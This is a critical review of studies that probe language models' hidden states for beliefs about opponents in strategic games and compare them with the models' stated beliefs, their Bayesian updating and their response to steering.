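Always answering 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Counting perfectly therefore does worse than this after one round and only matches it after two. The results are similar for total variation distance. After one round, the raw frequency is off by 0.33 on average, no better than a random guess, while the estimate with the two imaginary moves is off by 0.20.

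The histories in the study had up to 30 rounds. If every length from 1 to 30 is equally common, the average squared error is 0.022 for the raw frequency and 0.014 for the best estimate, and nearly three-quarters of the difference comes from games of three rounds or fewer. So a model that reported the exact raw frequency could still be less accurate than the probe, but by a large margin only in short games. After 15 rounds, knowing how the researchers drew the strategies barely improves the estimate. Splitting the published average by history length would show how much of the gap between the probe and the model's reports this explains.

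The wording of the question adds to the problem because it asks for the opponent's "most likely policy". If all strategies are equally likely beforehand, the most likely one after *n* rounds is the raw frequency. Reporting it is therefore a correct answer to the question, even though the probe's more cautious estimate will be closer to the truth on average.

The prompt also describes the opponent inaccurately. It says that all players want to maximise their payoff and may adapt their strategies over time, but the opponent follows a fixed strategy that doesn't depend on its payoffs. In the sample prompt, B earns the opponent more than A whatever the model does (8.9 rather than 6.5, or 5.3 rather than 3.8). Anyone who believed the prompt would expect B, and would give extra weight to recent rounds in case the opponent had changed its strategy. The probe learns from its training labels to ignore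 both statements. The CEO version of the prompt repeats both inaccurate statements.

Uniform strategies can't explain the gaps on the other targets. The poker prompt describes the deck, and the rules of The Chameleon state that a random player is the chameleon, so the model has the starting odds in both games. But the probe also learns from its labels how these particular players behave. A bet of 20 chips is informative only if you know which cards this opponent tends to bet 20 on. The probe can learn that from 1,300 labelled hands, while the model is given only one.

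Stated beliefs about cards do seem to make little use of the betting. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the games study, in two-player poker. They compared each belief with two calculated answers, one based only on the visible cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The stated beliefs were closer to the cards-only answer, but only by 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1.

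The gap between decoded and stated beliefs is hardest to attribute to the probe's training when the beliefs are about the equilibrium, because the payoffs in the prompt determine the answer and there is no opponent history. Training teaches a probe to predict near the average when the hidden state is uninformative, which would be enough to beat a stated belief that is worse than the average. But that would only match the majority baseline, and the probe did much better. The linear predictor described earlier was trained on the same labels and did no better than chance. The hidden state therefore makes available some information about the equilibrium that the model's stated answer doesn't reflect.

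### What happens when the questioned model gets training too?

The same imbalance appears in research that predates the games studies. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with direct questions on three sets of factual and reading questions. Probes were more accurate, by less than 1% in some cases and more than 20% in others. The paper attributes most of their success to better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. It also acknowledges that the probes learn from many examples while the questioned model gets none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9% and 4.0% on two of the question sets, and less accurate by 1.7% on the third.

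*Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) got worse results from questioning. Fine-tuning or calibrating the models' answers about word meanings made them somewhat more accurate, but still less accurate than the probes. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. They agree that training closes some of the gap but disagree about whether it closes all of it. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so an improvement afterwards doesn't prove that the original model already had the answer.

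For the strategic games, a fairer test would let the models being questioned learn from the same 2,600 matrix games or 1,300 poker hands as the probe, or at least tell them in the prompt how the opponents choose their moves.

### Bad format, no room to reason, or a failure to report?

Even if some of the gap remains after all this, it doesn't follow that the model has an accurate belief that it fails to express. The answer may get lost at the last step, when the model turns its scores for the possible replies into a single reply.

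*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, which is the chance that the probe scores a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one (0.5 is guessing).

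Before answering, the model gives "yes" and "no" each a score, and it answers with the higher-scoring word. The difference between these scores had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe or training, so the model did favour "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions. But it was biased towards "yes" by about 4.6 standard deviations, so it never answered "no". Subtracting a single constant, fitted on problems with a different logical structure, from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by removing the same bias.

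In this task, most of what the probe found was already in the model's output. The probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Villuri and colleagues call this failure miscalibration. They distinguish it from concealment, where a probe can decode the answer but the output scores don't reflect it, and from absence, where neither the probe nor the output scores reveal it.

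Another task in the paper is arguably more like reading a game history. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to check a claim about where it ends up. For long paths, the probe and the output scores did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.54. For short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. Adding a constant to the output scores could not close that gap, because AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

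Head starts for particular answers could also affect accuracy in the strategic games. Accuracy on the opponent's card depends only on which number from 1 to 20 the model gives the highest probability. A model inclined to say 7 whatever the betting will be less accurate, even if its probability for 7 rises and falls sensibly with the evidence. Such a bias is plausible, since Sobotka and colleagues found that the same models favour the letter A when they choose moves in the matrix games. Fitting one correction per card on the training hands would remove the head starts and give the questioned model some benefit from the labels. It would help less with the opponent's strategy, because there the model writes out its probabilities as numbers.

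The questions also instruct the model to give only the answer and not to "say anything else", so it can't write out any working first. Without working, it is hard to estimate a frequency from 27 rounds or an equilibrium from four payoffs.

Results from closed commercial models suggest that reasoning before answering makes a model's stated estimates much more accurate. Sobotka and colleagues asked the same questions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models were about as accurate as the best open-weight model or slightly better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, gave much more accurate estimates in almost all of the games. They differ from GPT-5.4 mini in more than the scratchpad, so running one model with and without its scratchpad would be better evidence. Nobody outside the companies can probe these models,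 so their internal beliefs might be more accurate than their stated ones.

In the open-weight models, the probe's estimate comes from a hidden state that exists before the model writes anything. If that hidden state contains a good estimate, the model reached it without written reasoning, so room to reason can't be the whole explanation for these models. The scratchpad may help the model turn a rough internal estimate into a number and let it redo the calculation from scratch.

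A longer answer doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probability that a forecasting model states at the end of its response. Both were equally good at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, with AUCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. But the model was overconfident. When it stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, only 44%. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. The model's statements contained the same information as its hidden states, but on a distorted scale. In the matrix games, that kind of distortion would make a belief score as less accurate on total variation distance.

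The gap between what the models encode and what they say in the games probably has several causes. For the opponent's strategy, an unhelpful question and the probe's training could explain much of it. For the card and the chameleon, no one has tried the output corrections that would test for head starts. The equilibrium gives the best evidence of a real failure to report, but it also requires the most calculation, and the model has to answer immediately. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models form accurate implicit beliefs that their words don't faithfully reflect. Their results fit that conclusion, but would look much the same if the models' answers were mostly miscalibrated and rushed.

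### Confident captures in a chess game

Inaccurate stated beliefs matter most when someone relies on them, for example by letting an AI agent act alone whenever it reports high confidence. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested stated confidence in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the role to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's Regent was, and the software logged the true location.

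The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 80 games against a fixed chess program. In 62 captures, the model had given a probability of at least 0.5 that the piece it was taking was the Regent, but it was right only once. A well-calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times. The captures came from two separate batches, and the model was right in none of the 22 in the first and one of the 40 in the second.

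Joshi also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Across all scored captures, the model scored 0.1445, while treating all of the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely would have scored 0.0203. The confident captures accounted for about 99% of this difference in both batches.

Other models did better, but the samples are very small. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. With a higher limit on response length, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear.

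The figure of 1 in 62 needs some care because captures are a biased sample. Pieces that are easy to take are less likely to be the Regent. Flash-Lite is also a poor representative of language models, because it came last of 15 in a separate test of calibration. Joshi argues that general overconfidence wouldn't concentrate the errors so heavily in confident captures. That argument is weak, because a squared-error score penalises confident mistakes most heavily anyway.

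The moves often had little to do with the stated beliefs. The model had named at least two possible squares for the Regent before 91 captures, but only 24 of those captures were on a named square, about as many as expected by chance. In one game it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then won after taking the Regent on a third square, a capture it made for ordinary tactical reasons.

The model may also have had no accurate belief to report. Once the Regent could move, no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, not even a hand-built one with full access to the game's internal state. This makes the model's confidence harder to defend, because it should have spread its probability widely. However, a probe trained on these games would soon learn from its labels to give every piece a low probability. It would then look far more accurate than the model's statements,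 even if it had found nothing in the hidden state.

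## When do the beliefs go wrong?

Most of the accurate beliefs in the previous section depended on a single inference, such as how often the opponent plays A. The decoded beliefs were much less reliable when Sobotka and colleagues tested tasks that combine several inferences, and when they tracked how beliefs changed from round to round.

### Combining several inferences

The combined tasks extend the game in which the model has to infer which of two described opponents it faces. The researchers made three versions and ranked them by "reasoning hops", the separate calculations that a model has to get right and put together:

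- With one hop, the prompt gives each type's strategy. The model has to estimate how often the opponent has played A and pick the type whose strategy is closer.
- With two hops, every round is either red or blue, and each type has one strategy for red rounds and another for blue ones. The model has to keep two separate estimates and match the pair.
- With three hops, the prompt gives a zero-sum payoff matrix for each type and no strategies. The model has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each matrix, estimate how often the opponent has played A, and pick the closer equilibrium.

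The one-hop and two-hop prompts left out the payoffs, so only the strategies could identify the type.

Over 800 games, the probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time at one hop but less than 65% at two. At three hops, accuracy either fell further or levelled off, and in some cases it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. For gpt-oss 20B at two hops, the search for the best layer selected layer 5, the earliest candidate. Early layers contained almost no information about the type even in the one-hop version, so the search probably found no layer that worked well.

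The versions also differ in how easy the two types are to tell apart, even for a player who calculates perfectly, as the sample prompts show. The three-hop prompt doesn't state the equilibrium strategies, but its payoffs imply that the opponent plays A with probability 0.51 under the first matrix and 0.70 under the second. The last column below gives an ideal Bayesian's accuracy after eight rounds, calculated from these strategies and assuming four rounds of each colour in the two-hop version.

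| Version | First type plays A | Second type plays A | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.28 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Two hops | 0.50 in blue rounds, 0.82 in red | 0.80 in blue rounds, 0.05 in red | over 98% |
| Three hops | 0.51 | 0.70 | 72% |

These are single examples, while the accuracies in the study are averages over many random games. But the two-hop version should generally be easier for an ideal player, because two random pairs of strategies are more likely than one to include a pair that is far apart. The models' drop in accuracy from one hop to two is therefore a failure to use the evidence.

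The three-hop result is harder to interpret because the evidence about the opponent's type may be weaker. In two-thirds of two-action zero-sum games with random payoffs, the equilibrium has the opponent always playing the same action. If the researchers drew both matrices without excluding such games, the two types would behave identically in 2/9 of the pairs, and nobody could do better than guess. The researchers may well have excluded these games, since they describe the equilibria as mixed and both equilibria in the sample prompt are. Even then, the types can be similar. In the sample prompt, their probabilities of playing a given action differ by only 0.19, so errors of 0.1 in the estimated equilibria or the opponent's frequency could easily lead a model to choose the wrong type.

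Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models can represent the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium separately but struggle to combine them. But moderate errors in each representation would produce much the same result, even if the model combined them correctly. Poor decoding of the opponent's type also doesn't always mean poor play, since the larger models chose the best response more often at three hops than at one.

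The hidden state might still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. In the poker transformer that Kamel and colleagues trained, a nonlinear probe identified hand ranks much better than a linear one did. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their experiment using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. Its accuracy declined in the same way, with the largest drop again between one hop and two, so the linear probe was probably not the main problem. The result doesn't rule that out, because a flexible probe needs more training games to find a complicated pattern, and a few thousand may be too few.

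The decline also appeared when the researchers put the type descriptions before or after the game history, renamed the actions, or used the version about a CEO. Full-precision and base versions of Qwen3 showed it too.

Among the closed models, GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs showed the same decline over 500 games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two with a scratchpad, were more accurate at two hops than at one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the second pair of strategies gave these models extra evidence, which they could use because they worked through the steps in writing. The ideal accuracies above support that explanation.

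### Which moves are easiest to recover?

A player estimating a fixed opponent's strategy should give every past move the same weight. Sobotka and colleagues looked for signs of unequal weighting in Llama 3.1 70B's hidden state in round 15. For each earlier round, they trained a probe to recover from that state whether the opponent had played A or B.

The researchers compared rounds by how quickly the probe learned. They counted how many epochs, or passes through the training data, a probe needed to reach 80% accuracy on the validation games, and averaged the count over ten training runs. Moves from the first and last rounds were the easiest, and about 20 epochs were enough to decode them almost perfectly. Moves from the middle rounds took the longest.

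The number of epochs a probe needs to learn a past move shows how prominent that move is in the hidden state, because training changes the probe's weights in small steps. If playing A rather than B shifts the hidden state a lot, small weights can separate the two cases, and the probe learns quickly. If the shift is slight, or other information blurs it, the probe needs larger or more precise weights and takes longer.

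Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. In round 15 of the one-hop game, the opponent's first move lined up with higher-variance directions than the opponent's type did, although the type is the information the model needs. The two analyses partly measure the same thing, because a probe also tends to learn fastest along high-variance directions.

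Sobotka and colleagues compare this pattern to people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. They warn that an opponent could exploit it by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. That would only work if the first and last moves influenced the model's belief or action more than the middle ones, which neither analysis tested. A model could base its choice on an exact count of how many times the opponent played A, even if the first and last moves stand out in its hidden state.

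A simple test can show whether a model gives some moves more weight than others. It compares two orderings of a history with seven As and seven Bs, one with the As at both ends and one with the As in the middle. Against a fixed opponent, the best estimate of the chance of an A is 0.5 in both cases, so if the decoded belief or the chosen action differs between them, the model is weighting the moves unequally. Sobotka and colleagues don't report an experiment like this.

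The order of observations affects models' estimates in at least one other setting. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave language models the same observations in different orders and had them estimate an unknown function for an optimisation task. Their final estimates could vary with the order, unlike those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for this purpose. This makes it more plausible that models weight moves unequally in games, but it doesn't show that they give the first and last moves the most weight.

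### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

For the third test, Sobotka and colleagues borrowed a measure from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* It compares how far a belief moves after each new piece of evidence with how far Bayes' rule says it should move. In the one-hop game, write *b̂*ₜ(1) and *b̂*ₜ(2) for the model's probabilities of the two types after round *t*, and π₁ and π₂ for their strategies. If the opponent plays *a*ₜ, the observed and expected updates are

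$$\hat\Delta_t = \log\frac{\hat b_t(1)}{\hat b_t(2)} - \log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(1)}{\hat b_{t-1}(2)}, \qquad\qquad \Lambda_t = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}.$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) for a round is the correlation between the observed and expected updates across all games. The slope of a straight line fitted to the same points shows how much the belief's log-odds move, on average, for each unit that Bayes' rule requires. A perfect Bayesian would have a BCC of 1 and a slope of 1.

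The two numbers measure different things. Take the earlier example, with strategies of 0.28 and 0.63, and compare a Bayesian with a player whose log-odds always move half as far:

| Opponent's move | Expected update | Bayesian's probability of first type | Half-size updater's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 50% | 50% |
| A | −0.81 | 31% | 40% |
| A | −0.81 | 16% | 31% |
| B | +0.67 | 28% | 38% |
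| A | −0.81 | 15% | 29% |

The second player has a BCC of 1, because its updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones, but its slope is only 0.5. A player whose updates were right on average but very noisy would have a slope of 1 and a low BCC.

Poker and The Chameleon have no stated strategies, so the researchers used the playing models to calculate the expected updates. In poker, for example, they gave the opponent's model each possible card in turn and recorded how likely it was to make the observed bet with that card. This treats the player as if it had the opponent's exact betting probabilities. A player may therefore have a low BCC in these games because it lacks information about the opponent's habits, even if it updates sensibly on the information it has.

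Internal beliefs had a much higher BCC than verbal ones in the early rounds, but both declined as the games went on. The BCC of internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, the slope started near 1 and then fell below it. Updates also shrank in other models and other games, though they still went in the right direction. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models increasingly under-react to new evidence, and warn that models may hold on to outdated hypotheses in long negotiations.

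The important finding in the games is that the slope starts near 1 and then falls. A slope below 1 does not by itself show decline over a long game, because models can also have low slopes when they update on a single piece of evidence. Imran and colleagues measured such updates, using evidence such as a stated taste in books when the question was someone's favourite novelist. The slopes they list for ten models range from about 0.30 to 0.48. Larger models had higher BCCs, but even the best of them moved less than half as far as their own probabilities implied.

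### Could the probe produce the decline?

A probe can make a model's beliefs look more or less confident than they are. If a probe halves every log-odds value, the slope halves too, but the BCC stays the same because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The exact value of the slope is therefore weak evidence about the model. But if the same probe is used in every round, a constant distortion can't explain a decline over time.

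A distortion that grows with the player's certainty could explain the smaller measured updates. Each B should raise the log-odds of the first type by 0.67 however sure the player already is, but this moves the probability from 50% to 66% and only from 93% to 96%. After ten rounds with these strategies, a Bayesian's log-odds favour the true type by about 2.6 on average, or 93%, so small changes near certainty soon become common. Distinguishing 93% from 96% does very little to reduce the cross-entropy loss used to train the probe. If the probe's output levels off there, the measured updates will shrink even though the belief is nearly right.

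The way a model stores the evidence could have the same effect. Suppose its hidden state represents the share of As so far, and the probe compares this share with the two candidate strategies. After one A and one B, another A raises the share from 0.50 to 0.67. After seven of each, another A raises it only to 0.53. Bayes' rule requires the same log-odds update both times, so the slope would fall steadily. If the noise in the hidden state stayed constant, the BCC would fall too, because the changes in the share would shrink relative to the noise.

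Such a model would still be good at identifying the opponent. By picking the closer strategy, it would switch from the first type to the second when the share of As passes 45.5%, while a Bayesian would switch at 45.1%. Its mistake would be not becoming more confident as evidence accumulates, which is much less serious than keeping an outdated hypothesis. Plotting the accuracy of the decoded type round by round would help distinguish these two mistakes. If accuracy keeps rising while the BCC falls, the problem is mostly confidence.

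Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Verbal beliefs also became less coherent over time, and measuring them doesn't involve a trained probe. In poker, the decline came within three turns, when a player should still be far from certain about a card with 20 possible values. But a weakness of the poker results is that they depend on the assumption that the player knows how its opponent bets.

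The BCC and slope of the closed models' verbal beliefs also declined in 500 matrix games, more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Do models generally under-react?

Other studies differ on the direction of the error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open-weight models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and recorded, after each flip, the probability the model gave to heads on the next one. Estimating the coin's bias is the same problem as estimating a fixed opponent's strategy. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones, up to 70 billion parameters, frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

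Some of that overshooting may come from the question, which asked the model to predict the next flip. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be answering correctly and still count as overconfident. The smaller models' estimates also sometimes differed visibly depending on whether the flips came all in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation.

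*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern over time. Its models searched for good combinations of experimental conditions, and a second language model read their beliefs from their written reasoning. The searching models over-reacted to the first results, but their later updates were better calibrated. The study rules out entrenchment in earlier beliefs in this task. Because these models wrote out their reasoning and chose their own experiments, the result doesn't contradict the decline in the matrix games, but it shows that updating doesn't always get worse as evidence accumulates.

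Poker gives the clearest evidence that models use an opponent's actions badly, at least in the beliefs they state. Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs were slightly closer to the card odds than to a calculation that included the betting. But the model also greatly underestimated how common weak hands are, giving "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference calculation. This mistake alone would make its beliefs inaccurate, even if it read the betting well.

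The model changed its beliefs as hands progressed, but the changes were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with those that Bayes' rule required. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", meaning that the updates were nearly the same size however strong the evidence was. The term is a little misleading because it suggests that the beliefs barely moved.

Their numbers also show why a slope below 1 can't be read simply as under-reaction. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of observed updates to the spread of expected ones. If "three to six times too large" refers to that ratio, the correlation of 0.06 gives a slope of about 0.2 to 0.4. A model can therefore respond weakly to the evidence while its beliefs change a lot for other reasons. In the matrix games, comparing the typical size of late updates with the size Bayes'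 rule requires would show whether beliefs had stopped changing or were changing for the wrong reasons.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found similar problems in smaller models. They asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for beliefs about the opponent's hidden state in five games, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice. They compared each answer with the belief a Bayesian would hold if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. The models' average total variation distance from this reference was between 0.25 and 0.29. A player who ignored the evidence and kept its starting belief would have had a distance of 0.17 to 0.23, so the models' stated beliefs were, on average, less accurate than that. They were still more accurate than a uniform guess, which had a distance of about 0.35.

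Giving the models a summary of earlier hands and a transcript of the recent ones increased the distance between their beliefs and the equilibrium reference, from 0.25 to 0.30 for the best model and from 0.29 to 0.36 for the worst. But only one of the four opponents played the equilibrium strategy. A model that used the transcript to learn how another opponent played could become more accurate while moving away from the reference. The result without memory is less open to this objection, because the models were told to assume an opponent they couldn't exploit.

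## Do the decoded beliefs cause the action?

Sobotka and colleagues decode beliefs from the hidden state that the model uses to pick its move, so those beliefs could affect the move, but they may not. For example, the same hidden state might contain the round number, and a probe could decode that number perfectly even if it had no effect on the model's move.

A correlation between decoded beliefs and moves wouldn't show that the beliefs cause the moves, because both come from the same prompt. A long run of As in the history could raise the decoded probability that the opponent will play A and, separately, make the model more likely to repeat the letter A. To test whether the belief affects the move, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the prompt the same, then see whether the move changes.

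*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, defines three terms that help separate the different claims. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new data of the same kind as its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without retraining, on inputs altered to give the feature a different value. It is steerable if pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction toward a new value makes the model behave as it would if the feature had that value. A probe's high accuracy on new games establishes only weak decodability, while showing that a belief causes the action requires something like steerability.

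### The steering experiment

Sobotka and colleagues tested this with steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. They used the probe's own weights as the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the layer where the probe had worked best, *w* is the vector of weights and α is a scaling factor. To push the belief towards "the opponent plays A", for example, one would add the probe's row of weights for A. If *w*_A and *w*_B are the rows for the two actions, adding *w*_A scaled by α raises the probe's log-odds for A by α*w*_A · (*w*_A − *w*_B), which is normally positive. The decoded belief therefore changes by construction, and the experiment tests whether the action changes too.

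The researchers compared the steered model's action probabilities with those of the unsteered model in a game where the targeted fact was true. In poker, for instance, they steered a model towards believing that its opponent held a higher card, then compared its play with how the unsteered model played against an opponent who did hold a higher card and bet accordingly. This comparison is sensible because it doesn't assume that the model plays well. If a model always responds badly to a strong opponent, steering it to believe it faces one should produce the same bad response.

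They tried scaling factors of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 on 50 held-out trials and kept the one that brought the steered play closest to the target, measured by total variation distance. They then ran 300 trials of the matrix games and 200 each of poker and The Chameleon, and counted how often steering moved the model's play closer to the target. Steering with no relevant effect should do so about half the time.

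In the matrix games, steering moved play closer in about 70% of trials. With 300 trials, the standard error is under 3 percentage points, so the rate is clearly above 50%. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the rate was close to 50%. Overall, the researchers describe the effects of steering as consistent but limited. The Chameleon is the hardest of the three games to interpret, because the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word and so had no probe weights to add.

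### What a rate of 70% can mean

The rate counts how often steering shifts the model's choices toward those it makes in the target game, regardless of how large the shift is. Suppose a model plays A with probability 0.20 in the original game and 0.90 in the target game. If steering raises the probability to 0.25, the trial counts as a success, although the model still plays B 75% of the time. A rate of 70% could therefore come from many tiny shifts.

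On the other hand, steering a belief should change nothing when the model has a dominant action, and about half of the random two-action games have one. Suppose that in those games, any small shift in the model's probabilities is equally likely to go towards the target or away from it. They would then contribute a success rate of 50%, and the overall rate could reach 70% only if steering succeeded in 90% of the other games:

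$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 70\%.$$

This calculation assumes an idealised player, and real models don't always recognise a dominant action. But it shows that the ceiling for this experiment may be well below 100%. Reporting games with and without a dominant action separately would also help test whether steering works by changing beliefs about the opponent. If steering shifted play just as much when an action was dominant, the vector would probably be affecting the action in some other way.

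The size of the push also matters. In the robot study, the researchers moved each hidden state just far enough for the probe's output to match the value it should have in the altered input. A single scaling factor gives the same push to a game where the belief needs to move from 0.6 to 0.7 and to one where it needs to move from 0.1 to 0.9, so it may go too far in the first and not far enough in the second. The same factor also means different things in different models, because the scale of hidden states varies widely. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the variance of each number in the hidden state, among texts of the same class, averaged about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

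Steering also leaves the prompt unchanged, so the added belief contradicts the history in the prompt. The best probes for the opponent's strategy in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B were at layer 10, so dozens of later layers could recover the real frequencies from the history and override the steering. In poker, steering the belief can't reproduce the part of the target difference that comes from bet size. An opponent with a higher card may bet 50 chips instead of 5, and a player facing the larger bet has more to lose by calling, whatever it believes about the card.

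Some of these problems would make a real link look weak, but one could make it look stronger than it is. Adding a vector may simply disrupt the model and pull extreme action probabilities towards 0.5, which will often bring them closer to the target by chance. Adding random vectors of the same length would give a better baseline than the assumed 50%.

### Following the belief through the layers

The model may form a good estimate in its middle layers and then lose it before choosing an action. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained probes at successive layers, at the last token before the move, to predict the true latent variable, the model's stated belief about it, and the model's next action.

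The latent variable remained decodable up to the layers where the action forms, and the later layers were often the best for predicting all three. The model therefore still had the information when it chose. This is only weak evidence that the model used it, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A model could carry an estimate to the final layers without using it to choose an action.

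The order in which the latent variable and the model's next action become decodable across layers is more suggestive. The action became gradually easier to predict, while the latent variable often became decodable in sudden jumps, usually just before the last improvement in predicting the action. In Llama 3.1 70B, decoding of the opponent's type improved sharply at around layer 30, and prediction of the action improved between layers 35 and 40. We would expect this order if the model first identified its opponent and then used the result to pick a move.

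Sobotka and colleagues rightly call this evidence correlational. Both improvements could follow from some earlier step, such as gathering the opponent's moves at the last token. In the example of the opponent's type, the tracing used the one-hop version of the game, and the sample prompt for that version gives no payoffs. If the tracing used the same prompt, the model couldn't infer from the opponent's type which action would earn more, so an improvement in predicting the action would not show that the model was working out a best response.

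Stated beliefs were easier to decode than the truth. The researchers say this is partly to be expected, since the model produces its statements by the same kind of processing that the probes read. They also take it as a sign that asking for a belief sets off processing similar to that behind the choice of an action. (They leave the equilibrium out of this comparison because the models' statements about it were worse than the majority baseline.)

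They also measured the correlation between the decoded probability that the opponent plays A and the probability that the model plays A. It stayed below 0.15 at every layer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and below 0.4 in gpt-oss 20B. Even a perfect player would have a correlation near zero, so these low values are not strong evidence that the models ignore their beliefs.

The reason is that the payoffs change from game to game. In the first payoff table, A is your best response when the opponent plays A with probability above 4/7. If you swap your two rows, A is the best response when that probability is below 4/7. Random payoffs make both versions equally likely. For any belief about the opponent, A is the best response in one version and B in the other, so pooling the games completely hides the connection between belief and action, even if the player follows its beliefs closely in each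 game.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the two larger models' lower correlations mean their play is closer to optimal in this respect. They may be right, but a player that ignored its opponent's moves would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations are more useful as a check for copying, since a model that tended to copy its opponent's favourite letter would show a clear positive correlation. Copying could also inflate the steering results, because the target game's history contains more As and a vector that simply promoted the letter A would move play in the right direction. The low correlations make copying an unlikely explanation for most of the steering effect in the larger models, but it remains more plausible for gpt-oss 20B.

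### A good probe can be a poor handle

The main objection to treating weak steering effects as evidence of a weak link between belief and action is that the direction that best predicts a belief may not be the one the model uses to choose its action. A probe is trained to find the combination of activations that best predicts the belief, and this can include activations that don't affect the model's choice.

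A probe's accuracy doesn't reveal how well its direction steers the model, because steering also depends on how later layers use the hidden state. In a hidden state with only two numbers, the first might be the belief plus some disturbance caused by, say, the length of the prompt, and the second might be the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the belief exactly, so the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. If later layers use only the first number to choose an action, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that number by only 0.71, while a push of the same length along the first number alone changes it by 1. If later layers instead perform the same subtraction as the probe, the probe's direction is the most efficient one to push along.

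The usual alternative is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent. In the example, it points along the first number, because the disturbance averages out. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between the two, given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W describes how the hidden states vary among texts of the same class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation and gives a direction suited to probing. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the mean difference.

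They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push disturbs a model more in general, so they set the strength of each push to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. This held in 59 of 60 cases in a wider check across layers. For sentiment, however, a direction between the two extremes had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

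This makes the objection serious for the games study, which steered with probe weights, but we still don't know how much stronger the effect would have been with another vector. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions with a formula, and they caution that their results don't directly cover trained probes like the ones in the games. Truthfulness and sentiment may also behave differently from a probability the model has to work out from a history. It would be easy to compare the vectors in the matrix games, where the alternative would be the average hidden state against opponents who mostly play A minus the average against those who mostly play B.

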